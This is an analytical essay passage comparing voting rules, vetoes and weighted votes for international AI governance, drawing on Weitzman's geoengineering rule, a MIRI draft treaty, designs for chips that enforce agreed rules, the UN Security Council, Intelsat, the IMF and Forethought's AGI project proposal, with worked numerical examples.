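The rules discussed so far either accept or reject a proposal, but members could also choose how widely to deploy a system. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) derives a rule for such choices from the case of solar geoengineering, the spraying of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This is so cheap that one state could do it alone, and it would affect every other state, so the state that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. Weitzman calls that state a free driver, in contrast to a free rider, who leaves others to pay for a common benefit.

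In his model, each member has a preferred level. The member loses λ for each unit above that level and 1 − λ for each unit below it, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If too much is worse than too little, λ is greater than 0.5. With λ = 0.75, an excess is three times as bad as a shortfall of the same size.

Now consider a small increase. Let s be the share of members who want more than the current level. Each of them gains 1 − λ per unit, and everyone else loses λ. The increase reduces the total cost if

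s(1 − λ) > (1 − s)λ,

which simplifies to s > λ. The group should therefore raise the level as long as more than a share λ wants more. It should stop at the highest level that at least a share λ of members wants to reach or exceed. (If exactly a share λ wants more, the total cost is the same over a range of levels.) For λ = ½ the result is the median member's preferred level, the familiar outcome of majority rule.

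Weitzman proves that the same level results when an increase needs at least a share λ of the votes and a reduction needs only 1 − λ. He proposes λ = ¾ for geoengineering, so three quarters of the votes could raise the level and one quarter could lower it. He calls the number somewhat arbitrary and says a more cautious person might choose four fifths.

For AI, the level could be how much access people have to a model, with 0 meaning no use, 1 isolated testing, 2 use by a few vetted organisations, 3 sale to paying customers and 4 free public access. Suppose A and B prefer level 4, C prefers 3, D prefers 2 and E prefers 0. If any one member can deploy alone, the result is level 4. Majority rule gives level 3. With λ = ¾, an increase needs four of the five votes and a reduction needs two. Four members want at least level 2, but only three want level 3 or higher, so the result is level 2. The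 total loss is 2.75 at level 2, compared with 3 at level 1 and 3.5 at level 3.

Under these thresholds, the result doesn't depend on the model's starting level. If the model is already at level 4, C, D and E have more than enough votes to bring it down to level 2. Under a rule requiring a two-thirds vote for any change, their three votes out of five would be too few even to reduce it to level 3, and the model would stay at level 4 because somebody had deployed it before the vote. Weitzman's rule removes the advantage that developers have when deployment is allowed until a restriction passes.

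Some existing decision rules set a low threshold for one of the two outcomes. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, as Forethought describes them, a final ruling in a dispute takes effect unless all members agree to reject it, so one member's support is enough for it to take effect.

Letting a minority order a reduction increases false alarms. If each member wrongly judges a safe system unsafe 10% of the time and two votes are enough to withdraw it, the group withdraws a safe system 8.1% of the time. Customers would hesitate to build a hospital service on a model that two members could switch off, and those members could use the threat to demand something unrelated. The rule also works only for access that can be revoked. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, no vote can recall them. Publication should therefore face a higher threshold than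 revocable access.

The most enthusiastic developer also has no obvious reason to accept the rule, since without the rule it gets its preferred level. Weitzman admits that he has no good answer for states in that position. He suggests that the parties should ideally settle λ before they know who would gain from a high or low value.

The outcome in the two running cases depends heavily on λ. With λ = ¾, four of five members are enough to deploy in both cases, and E can't order a withdrawal because it has only 20% of the votes. With λ = 0.8, A, B, C and D have exactly the 80% they need to deploy, but E has exactly the 20% it needs to reverse the decision, so deployment could go back and forth indefinitely. In Weitzman's model this is a tie, because the four supporters gain 0.2 each and E loses 0.8. E can reliably prevent deployment only if λ is above 0.8, but it can then do so in the small-loss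 case as well.

Weitzman assumes that the loss per unit of excess is the same for all members, as is the loss per unit of shortfall. He calls this a very strong assumption and says that his result depends on it. In the large-loss case, E loses 15 while the average supporter gains 2.5, so λ is 15 / 17.5, or about 86%. Four votes out of five are too few, and deployment fails. In the small-loss case, λ is 6 / 8.5, or about 71%, and deployment passes. The rule selects the option with the larger total in both cases, but only if someone works out the stakes first and sets λ separately for each decision. If losses per unit also differ between members, the group has to compare the total gain of those who want more access with the total loss of those who don't. A vote count can't make that comparison unless members with larger stakes have more votes.

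The assumption that each extra unit does the same harm may be just as unrealistic for AI. A model could be harmless to E with ten vetted users but disastrous once one hostile group gets access. Members could then agree on the direction of every small step and still pass the point where most of the damage occurs.

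## Vetoes held by single members

A veto lets one member stop a proposal alone. Unanimity gives everyone a veto, but a rule can also give one only to E. Suppose deployment needs three of the five votes, including E's. Of the 32 possible sets of supporters, 11 can pass a proposal, compared with 16 under simple majority and one under unanimity. If each member is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others, 34% of proposals pass. Under unanimity only 3% pass, because A, B, C and D also have vetoes. Their vetoes don't make E any safer, since the others can't outvote E under either rule.

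A veto's effect depends on who holds it, which decisions it covers and what happens when the holder uses it. Using a veto usually keeps the status quo in place, so a veto favours whoever is content with the status quo.

### Blocking a deployment or blocking a restriction

If the system stays unused until the members approve it, a veto over deployment protects E. E loses from deployment in both cases, so it vetoes both, and the total is zero each time. This prevents a net loss of 5 in the large-loss case and a net gain of 4 in the small-loss case. If a share p of proposals resemble the large-loss case and the rest resemble the small-loss case, deploying every time gives an average total of 4 − 9p. E's veto therefore raises the average total only if p is above 4/9, or about 44%. When p is lower, E still has no reason to approve deployment unless the others compensate it.

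If A is already running the system, a veto over restrictions protects A instead, because A can block a restriction even if B, C and D change their minds and side with E. The veto doesn't help E, which never wants to block a restriction. Services Australia, for example, would have needed a veto over OpenAI's use of agents on the live internet, because a veto over new rules for such agents would have helped only the companies that run them.

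An expiry date on a permit can change whom a veto protects. If A has a permanent permit, stopping the system takes a new decision, which A can block. If the permit lasts a year and renewal needs everyone's agreement, E can stop the system by refusing to renew it. Details like this determine whom the vetoes protect in two proposals for international control of AI.

### Two veto holders in a draft agreement

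In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a complete draft treaty. They think superintelligence, AI far better than people at every cognitive task, could kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025.

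Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General. Every "proactive" Council decision needs consensus, and without it the proposed change fails. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Article IV separately lets either founding member block any training run above 10²² FLOP, which needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

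Read together, the two articles give each of the two states these vetoes:

| Decision | If the US or China refuses | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run can't start | Those who want less training |
| Exempt an activity, such as medical AI, from the limits | The limits apply | Those who want less training |
| Raise a training limit | The lower limit stays | Those who want less training |
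| Lower a training limit permanently | The higher limit stays or returns | Those who want more training |
| Pause a run that shows worrying behaviour | The run can continue | Those who want more training |
| Appoint a Director-General or adopt a budget | The post stays empty or the budget fails | Those who want a weaker technical body |

The Council also approves challenge inspections, which are inspections of sites suspected of a violation. On a plain reading, the consensus rule might let the United States or China block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly compensates by supporting each state's independent intelligence gathering.

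A veto over appointments can let one member disable an institution without changing any of its rules. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can lower a limit immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so either state can end the restriction by doing nothing. (The draft doesn't make clear whether either state could veto the change sooner.) If the change instead stayed in force until the Council agreed to lift it, either state could use its veto to keep the restriction.

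### States without a seat

An exposed state outside the Council gains something from the draft, because the ban on large training runs is the status quo and doesn't need a vote. But it can't stop the United States and China from jointly raising the limit or allowing an exemption. The Council may invite selected states to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, though they don't get a vote.

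In the five-member example, suppose A and B form the Council. An exemption passes whenever both support it, as they do in 8 of the 32 possible sets of supporters. The votes of C, D and E make no difference. A gains 4 from deployment and B gains 3, so both approve it in the large-loss case as well as the small-loss case. If E later asks for a restriction, either A or B can veto it.

The draft mainly covers training and research, and lets people keep using existing AI, so a state whose hospitals are vulnerable to an existing model gets no veto over that model's use. The state could try to join the Council, but Scher and colleagues expect membership to depend on negotiations and suggest adding states with significant power or leverage over AI development. They don't mention exposure to risk as a reason for a seat. Adding a member presumably needs consensus too, so either founder could block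 it. A new member also couldn't refuse a training run on site, because Article IV reserves that power for American and Chinese inspectors.

There are good reasons for such a small Council. Any agreement needs the two leading AI powers, and the Council can respond faster when fewer states must agree to a change. The draft's main concern is also human extinction, which would kill Americans and Chinese along with everyone else, so other states can rely to some extent on the Council's self-interest. They can rely on it much less for harms that would fall mostly outside the two countries, such as attacks on old software that neither still uses.

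### Named approvers or a share of the votes

In *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips that enforce agreed rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two ways of changing those rules. Under the first, every member of a named group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must sign a change. Under the second, a change needs k of n votes, and some states may have more votes than others.

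Named approvers make it hard for one political camp to use the rules against another. But they make new restrictions hard to pass, because every approver must consider the danger serious enough. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most risk-tolerant approver largely decides the outcome, and that this approver will generally be more risk-tolerant in a larger group. If each approver accepts a necessary restriction 90% of the time, independently of the others, three approvers pass it 73% of the time and ten pass it only 35% of the time. When the proposal is to deploy, requiring unanimity favours caution instead.

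With k-of-n voting, a state can block a change by itself only if it has more than n − k votes, which leaves the others with fewer than k. (Aarne and Petrie write "at least" n − k, but with exactly n − k the others would still have k votes.) If each of the five members has one vote and a change needs four, no single member has a veto.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject an arrangement in which they can be outvoted. The others could pass a rule that slows down the kind of chip or model that one state mainly uses, perhaps to make it share its technology. Major states would therefore negotiate for an effective veto, either as named approvers whose consent is required or through enough extra votes to block a decision. Smaller states could share a single approver's seat. The argument for k-of-n voting is that it lets a large majority act against a state that has become too powerful.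 States might accept that if they were unsure enough about which state that would be, but the United States and China can already tell that it would probably be one of them.

### What happens when the rules expire

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each set of rules expires after a limited period, such as three months. A new set needs every approver's signature, but a majority can extend the old one. Without that option, a failed negotiation would shut down every chip under the agreement. Each approver could then demand large concessions for its signature, and one that had secretly found a way around the controls could refuse to sign, shutting down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

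If an extension needs only one signature, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If it needs signatures from two of three approvers, any two can threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this pressure if a group used it to obtain more safety or a fairer distribution of the benefits.

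Suppose all five members in the running example are approvers, so each can veto a change to the rules, while any three can extend the existing rules. E can block any change that would expose it to a new danger. But if the existing rules already allow the harmful deployment, A, B, C and D can extend them every three months, and any one of them can veto stricter rules. E's veto therefore doesn't protect it from dangers that the first set of rules allows. If every extension needed all five signatures, E could stop the deployment, but D could also shut everything down over an unrelated complaint.

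A fallback ruleset makes such deadlocks less damaging. When the current rules expire, chips switch to a more restrictive baseline instead of stopping. The baseline always allows small-scale computation, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. If the baseline allowed most uses other than research on new AI, members might not need a way to extend the old rules. States might also accept k-of-n voting more readily, since a state that disliked a new set of rules could stay on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept an indefinite ban on advanced AI research, and they expect the baseline to be very hard to build at first.

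A fallback baseline reduces the harm from each deadlock, but it also gives members less reason to avoid one. Suppose every extension needs E's signature, and a lapse would also shut down other AI systems that are worth 10 to E. E would accept losing 10 to avoid losing 15 in the large-loss case, but not to avoid losing 6 in the small-loss case. It would therefore block only the deployment that reduces the total, though the shutdown would also badly hurt everyone else. If the baseline preserves 8 of the 10 that E would lose, E loses only 2 from a lapse and refuses to sign in both cases.

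Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. One way to create it is to let users ignore any update they don't want. This protects users against abusive new rules, but it effectively gives each of them a veto over new restrictions. The members could then never tighten the rules in response to evidence that a permitted use was more dangerous than they had thought. A ratchet that only allowed stricter rules would protect E but make early mistakes permanent.

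### The Security Council

The best-known veto in international politics belongs to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, any decision that isn't procedural needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, including those of all five. In practice, an abstention by a permanent member doesn't block a decision. If no member abstains, 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of yes and no votes pass a decision, or 2.6%. With the same nine-vote threshold but no vetoes, 30% would.

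These vetoes were allocated by power, with the permanent seats going to the main victors of the Second World War. The usual defence is that great powers would leave an organisation that could outvote them on matters of war. This argument resembles Scher and colleagues' case for a Council of two. It explains why powerful states must take part, but giving them vetoes doesn't protect the states most likely to suffer.

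When a veto stops a resolution, the Council takes no action, which suits a state already using force. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 11 members voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Ukraine, the state at risk, had no seat on the Council.

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter limits the veto by requiring a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and on settlement through regional bodies under Article 52(3). The requirement doesn't cover decisions under Chapter VII, such as imposing sanctions or authorising force. States have rarely insisted on it even where it applies, partly because a member can deny that the matter is a "dispute".

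An AI body could adopt a broader version, under which a developer may not vote on restrictions on its own system. A could no longer veto such a restriction, but E would still lose the vote, because B, C and D also gain from the system and would defeat the restriction by three votes to one. The rule could even hurt E if the others treated E as a party to the dispute and made it abstain too.

The principle behind Article 27(3), that nobody should judge their own case, is more persuasive against A's veto than against E's. Although E isn't impartial, it would be deciding whether to bear a harm itself, while A would be deciding whether somebody else should bear one.

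### A joint board that one company reportedly bypassed

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the processes that Microsoft and OpenAI established in 2021 for their joint Deployment Safety Board. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products. According to Microsoft, they reviewed several advanced models this way, including GPT-4.

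A later investigation by *The New Yorker* gives a less reassuring account. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without the board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by former OpenAI leaders Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. This evidence is substantial, but Microsoft's statement doesn't confirm the account.

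Both accounts may be true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its public release in 2023 even if Microsoft had tested the model earlier without approval. If the report is right, Microsoft was able to deploy alone, even though both companies formally had to agree, because it had a working copy of the model and a search engine to put it in. A veto holder needs to find out about a deployment in time and be able to stop it, for example through control over the model or a penalty larger than the gain from deploying.

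The people in India whom Microsoft reportedly exposed to the model had no say either, and they couldn't complain because they didn't know about the test. A working veto for OpenAI would have protected them only to the extent that OpenAI cared about their interests or its own reputation.

### Voting on changes to a shared model

A veto can also go wrong when everyone obeys it. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, describes simulations in which three parties share a small neural network that contains a published rule. A typical rule determines which electronic parts are safe to use in a spacecraft. Each party has private test records showing that the rule is wrong for some of its own cases. The parties propose edits to the shared network, and in pilot experiments they voted on these edits under several voting rules.

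When two of the three votes were enough, an edit that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it didn't affect. Unlike A, B, C and D, those two didn't need to gain anything. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn and the network kept switching between them.

Requiring everyone's agreement prevented some of this but caused different errors. When some records were mislabeled, a mistaken party vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 random sets of records (16%). In one conflict between two parties, the only change that all three parties accepted fell in a range where one of them had no test records, and it broke as many cases as it fixed. That party could have vetoed the change but didn't know it should. Services Australia might have been in the same position, since officials there learned of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI.

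Vetoes also revealed private information. One party proposed a series of edits and watched how another party voted. After nine proposals, it estimated the other party's secret limit as 37, when the true value was 38. This could be a serious problem for an exposed member of an AI body. If E vetoes every model that is good at attacking one kind of old software, anyone who sees the votes can work out what E's computers run on. E might have to choose between accepting a dangerous deployment and revealing its weakness.

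A party could also lie about its own exceptions without the others vetoing its edit, because the false value still improved on the original rule. The others couldn't detect the lie from their own records.

O'Hare then tried a rule under which a veto stood only if an independent test house remeasured the disputed cases and confirmed the objection. This resolved the conflicts, and the parties had to disclose only between 1 and 13 records. But the simulation used the true answers as the test house's results, so, as O'Hare acknowledges, the remedy "works by construction". A real test house would sometimes be wrong, and somebody would have to pay it and give it access.

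O'Hare's final design doesn't use votes. Instead, a neutral body checks each edit against its own set of test cases, which no party chose. O'Hare knows of no use for which such a set exists yet. The experiments also differ greatly from decisions about AI deployment. They involve three simulated parties and questions with correct answers, so the 16% doesn't estimate how often states would block a safe system. The finding about private information probably applies more widely, since any informative vote reveals something about the voter's reasons.

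### Vetoes that apply only in some cases

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the people exposed to the consequences of military uses of AI research a veto over those uses. These people include communities under surveillance and civilians in regions where armies use autonomous weapons. The paper argues that they know things about the harm that outside experts don't, and that consulting them without giving them the power to refuse leaves them dependent on others' goodwill.

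Their veto would apply only to credible risks that meet conditions set in advance, such as surveillance of marginalised groups or violations of international law. The holders would decide collectively, others could appeal, and the rules would protect anyone who objected from retaliation. These limits address a problem with E's veto, which leaves the group worse off by 4 in the small-loss case.

The paper provides little evidence that such vetoes work. Its mathematical model assumes that a veto is fully enforceable, so it can't be used to test whether a developer would obey one. The paper also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but the agency's inspectors can't forbid anything. If a state breaks its commitments, the agency can report it to the Security Council, where five states hold vetoes. Ethics boards in medical research are a better precedent, because a study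 can't start until the board approves it.

To see what an independent check would add in the two cases, suppose E may use its veto only if an assessor finds that deployment would reduce the total, meaning that E's expected loss is above 10. Suppose also that both cases are equally common and that the assessor identifies each correctly 90% of the time.

| Rule | Average total | Average result for E |
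|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | −0.5 | −10.5 |
| E may always veto | 0 | 0 |
| E may veto if the assessor agrees | +1.55 | −3.45 |

The assessor improves the average total if it is right more than 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. That accuracy is easy to reach if the assessor can test the system on a copy of E's computers, but perhaps not if it must estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. E is much better off than under simple majority, but it still loses 3.45 on average. Most of that loss comes from the small-loss case, where the assessor is usually right to reject the veto.

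The members could instead let E veto any deployment with more than a 1% chance of ruining it, whatever the total. E could then block deployment in both cases if losing 150 would ruin it. E's protection therefore depends largely on the condition chosen, and a higher standard of proof weakens the veto further. If the other members heard appeals against the veto, it would give E no protection, because A, B, C and D would vote for deployment again. E needs appeals to go to a body that none of those four controls.

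A member could also have the power to delay a deployment but not to block it permanently. Six months might be enough for E to replace its old software, which could turn the large-loss case into the small-loss case or better. A, B, C and D would lose much less than under a permanent veto. But a delay helps only if E has the money and staff to use the time, and the members would have to decide in advance whether E may ask for another six months if it isn't ready.

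## Votes weighted by money or capability

Under weighted voting, some members cast more votes than others. A member's number of votes is its voting weight, and a proposal passes when its supporters' weights add up to the threshold. Organisations usually take the weights from something they can measure, such as how much money each member pays in or how much it uses a shared system. A body for AI could use investment, or a measure of capability such as each member's stock of advanced chips. (Weights could also follow exposure to harm, which would give E the most votes rather than the fewest.)

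A member's voting weight is a poor guide to its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the result. Suppose that X has 50 votes, Y has 49 and Z has 1, and that a proposal needs 51 to pass. X can pass it with either Y or Z but not alone, and Y and Z together have only 50 votes. Y and Z therefore have equal voting power.

### Two ways to measure power

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, counts how often a member is decisive, meaning that a winning set of supporters would lose without that member.

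| Supporters | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 99 | X and Y |
| X and Z | 51 | X and Z |
| X, Y and Z | 100 | X |

X is decisive three times, and Y and Z once each. Dividing by the total of five gives X 60% of the power and Y and Z 20% each.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954. In their index, members join the supporters one at a time, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. Three members can join in six orders. X is pivotal in the four orders where it comes second or third. Y is pivotal only in the order XYZ, and Z is pivotal only in the order XZY. The Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which a member is pivotal, so X has 67% and Y and Z have 17% each.

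With n members, the index adds

s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

for every losing set of s other members that a member turns into a winning one. This treats every number of other supporters, from none to all, as equally likely. The Banzhaf index treats every set as equally likely, which makes near-unanimity rare in a large group because few sets contain almost everyone.

A member can have votes but no power to affect the result. In the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972, West Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five members' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, and Luxembourg's single vote could never decide whether such a proposal passed. Z would be in the same position if the threshold in the first example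 were 52 instead of 51.

Both indices are calculated from the voting rule alone, without regard to what the members want. Z has 20% of the power only because the calculation assumes that X and Y often disagree. If they always vote together, Z's vote never changes the outcome. E has this problem in the two running cases, because A, B, C and D all want to deploy.

### Intelsat's two agreements

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built and ran a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone but wanted a joint project, largely for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted weighted votes, and it kept the negotiations out of the UN partly because it expected developing countries to favour one vote per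 state.

Each member's vote was weighted by its use of the system, which the negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which increased the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Even with a technical measure like telephone traffic, negotiators could choose a definition that favoured the largest member.

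The official text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, probably because someone swapped two digits. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes in total, which would shrink everyone else's share in proportion. If they took the full 17%, a 61.0% share would fall to about 50.6%, still a majority, while a 60.1% share would fall below half.

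Ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone. Other members with at least 8.5 votes had to attend, but they didn't have to agree. Fourteen matters, including the choice of satellites, budgets, charges and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. This gave the United States a veto, but it also needed partners to pass anything. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 votes between them, so the United States needed at least one European state.

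After sixty days without a decision, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes for four of the fourteen matters: the type of satellites, budget items, contracts and launches. The UK Foreign Office text limits this to the work needed for basic global coverage, but Forethought's summary omits that limit. At the original weights, Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly enough votes to let the United States go ahead without Europe. As soon as newcomers received votes, the three countries' combined share fell below 8.5, so the United States would have needed a fourth partner.

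This gave a dissatisfied member little protection. To block a major decision that the United States supported, opponents needed more than 26.5 of the other 39 votes. Britain, France and West Germany together had 20.6. If Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States, the six largest European members couldn't block it without a seventh. After sixty days, all of Europe couldn't block the four matters with the lower requirement.

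The United States had obtained a quick agreement by promising to renegotiate it later, and a second agreement took effect in 1973. *Article IX* of that agreement, as reproduced by the Japanese space agency JAXA, caps any governor's share of the votes at 40% and divides the excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needs the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they have.

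Intelsat's voting rules weakened the largest member's veto without giving small members one. A member at the 40% cap could block a two-thirds majority of votes alone, since the others had only 60%. But the others could still overrule it if all but three governors agreed, so it needed at least three more governors to block a decision. An exposed member with few votes also needed three other governors on its side, and those four had to have more than a third of all votes.

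According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously under the first agreement. The weights may still have influenced those decisions, because members who know they would lose a vote have a reason to settle for less beforehand.

### The IMF's 85% threshold

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries in financial difficulty. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* require 85% of the total voting power for any change in quotas. According to the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), the United States had 16.53% of the votes in April 2017. The other members together had 83.47%, so they could not change quotas without American agreement. Japan had the second-largest share, 6.16%, which was too small to block a change alone.

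Despite its veto, the United States can't pass anything alone, nor can it alone block decisions that need only a 70% majority. According to an IMF list of special majorities, these include suspending a member's voting rights.

A member needs only slightly more than 15% of the votes to block a decision that requires 85%, so the United States could give up votes above that level without weakening its veto. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that the United States has let its share fall over time to make room for new members, while protecting its veto over major decisions.

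This veto also covers changes to the weights. Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* describes an earlier reform that waited more than five years for approval by the US Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024. In 2017 it had only 6.09% of IMF votes. In December 2023 the members approved a 50% increase in quotas that left voting shares unchanged, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. Even that increase was still waiting for Congress in April 2026, as Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026) reported. AI capabilities can shift between countries much faster than shares of the world economy, so votes weighted by capability could be out of date within a year or two, and the members who benefited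 from the old weights might be able to block new ones.

The IMF makes a small correction for its poorest members by dividing 5.502% of all votes equally among all members, according to the text of an amendment published by the Australian Parliament. With about 190 members, each gets roughly 0.03% of the total in these "basic votes". The IMF presented the reform as a way to give low-income countries more of a voice. In 2017, basic votes made up around 70% of Montenegro's votes, yet Montenegro had only 0.04% of the total.

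Under a high threshold, any group of the right size can block a decision if votes are equal, but if votes are weighted, the group's share of the votes matters instead. An 85% threshold gives the United States a veto at the IMF, while Montenegro would still need allies with almost 15% of the votes to block a decision. Amendments to the IMF's Articles of Agreement also need acceptance by three fifths of the members, with each member counting once, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*.

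### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would train the most advanced models only through a joint project, which would hire one or more companies to build them. Choosing when to deploy a model would be a major decision with its own threshold. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but the details are precise enough to use in calculations.

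Members would vote and invest in proportion to their equity. The United States would have 52%. The eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that neither train very large models without permission nor attack members. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

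Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds, and the United States could block those too, because everyone else has at most 48%. It might also be able to pass them alone, depending on which equity counts, but the proposal doesn't specify that.

Suppose the threshold is two thirds of all equity, but only the founders vote. Together they hold 67%, just above the required 66.67%, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point of equity has a veto. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of 1.875 points, all nine founders have the same Banzhaf index, about 11%, although the United States has almost 28 times as many votes as each of the others. If their shares follow the size of their economies, New Zealand gets only about 0.2 points and has no veto. It would also fall short of the 1% of investment that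 the proposal requires for a board seat.

If only the founders' equity counts, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, or 77.6%, and can pass every major decision alone. It can do this whenever the votes that count total 78 or fewer, because its 52 points are then at least two thirds of them. The founders and the countries in good standing have 77 between them, so if companies bought all the equity for sale, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes and could still decide alone.

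The other countries' votes would matter on equity alone only if governments bought more than 1 of the 23 points for sale. If countries in good standing don't vote, governments would have to buy more than 11. The draft treaty in the appendix lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, which suggests that countries in good standing don't vote.

### The clause about the founders

In the proposal's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders. This clause is missing from the draft treaty, perhaps by oversight. Two thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need five of the other eight to agree.

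| Votes that count | Who can pass a major decision without the clause | Who can pass it with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| All equity, only founders voting | The US and every founder with more than ⅓ point | The same |
| Founders' equity only | The US alone | The US and five other founders |
| Equity of founders and countries in good standing | The US alone | The US and five other founders |
| All equity, with governments owning all of it | The US and others with at least 14⅔ points | The US, five other founders and at least 14⅔ points besides the US share |

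If only the founders' equity counts, the clause ends American control by letting any four other founders block a decision. The United States' Banzhaf index falls from 100% to 25%, and each other founder's rises from zero to 9.4%. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the United States 44% and the others 6.9% each. The two indices differ so much because only the United States can stop a proposal that all the others support, and the Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to such near-unanimous cases.

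The clause matters just as much if governments buy all the equity for sale. Without it, the United States could reach two thirds with the votes of new investors and countries in good standing, even if all eight other founders objected.

Other protections also depend on the clause. Amending the treaty and deciding whether a country is in good standing are both major decisions. If the United States alone has the supermajority needed to pass them, the requirement doesn't constrain it, and it can rewrite the voting rules or cut a critic off from trade in AI products.

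The summary also proposes physical controls. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and nobody could decrypt the model weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. If each founder could use the switches alone, even New Zealand could stop the project's systems, regardless of its votes. But the draft treaty omits these controls too, and it places half the computing power in the United States.

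### Why members might accept such weights

The main argument for weighted votes, as for great-power vetoes, is that powerful states may stay out without them. Forethought's overview of international organisations gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Its members wouldn't accept weighted voting, and the United States didn't join. Rising powers can also demand more votes. According to the Congressional Research Service, many observers think China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes, partly because it was dissatisfied with its share of votes in other institutions.

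One exception to this pattern is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, which Western powers joined even though every member had one vote. Forethought attributes this to the agreement's role as a negotiating forum and the ease of leaving it. Joining an organisation that could stop a profitable deployment would be a much bigger commitment.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that giving states equal votes is unfair to people, because around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It recommends fixing the weights in advance, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. Weights that rise with capability avoid this, but they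 reward members for building more computing power, which is a bad incentive in a body meant to slow a race.

A member's fear of being outvoted is a stronger reason to give it a veto than to let it decide alone. The United States has long belonged to the IMF, where it can veto major decisions but can't make them alone. AI is a harder case because a powerful member could leave and deploy by itself, so it might refuse a rule that let others stop it. How much constraint it accepts depends on what else it gets from joining. Suppose member A gains 4 from each deployment and a stricter rule would block one in four. The rule reduces A's average gain by 1 per proposed deployment, and A should still join if sharing costs and having access to its partners' technology are worth more than that.

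The United States accepted Intelsat's 12.5-vote requirement even though it could have built the system without partners. Forethought argues that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, because the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC are essential to the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and the other founders would therefore have a reasonable chance of getting the founders' clause into the treaty if they insisted on it before joining.

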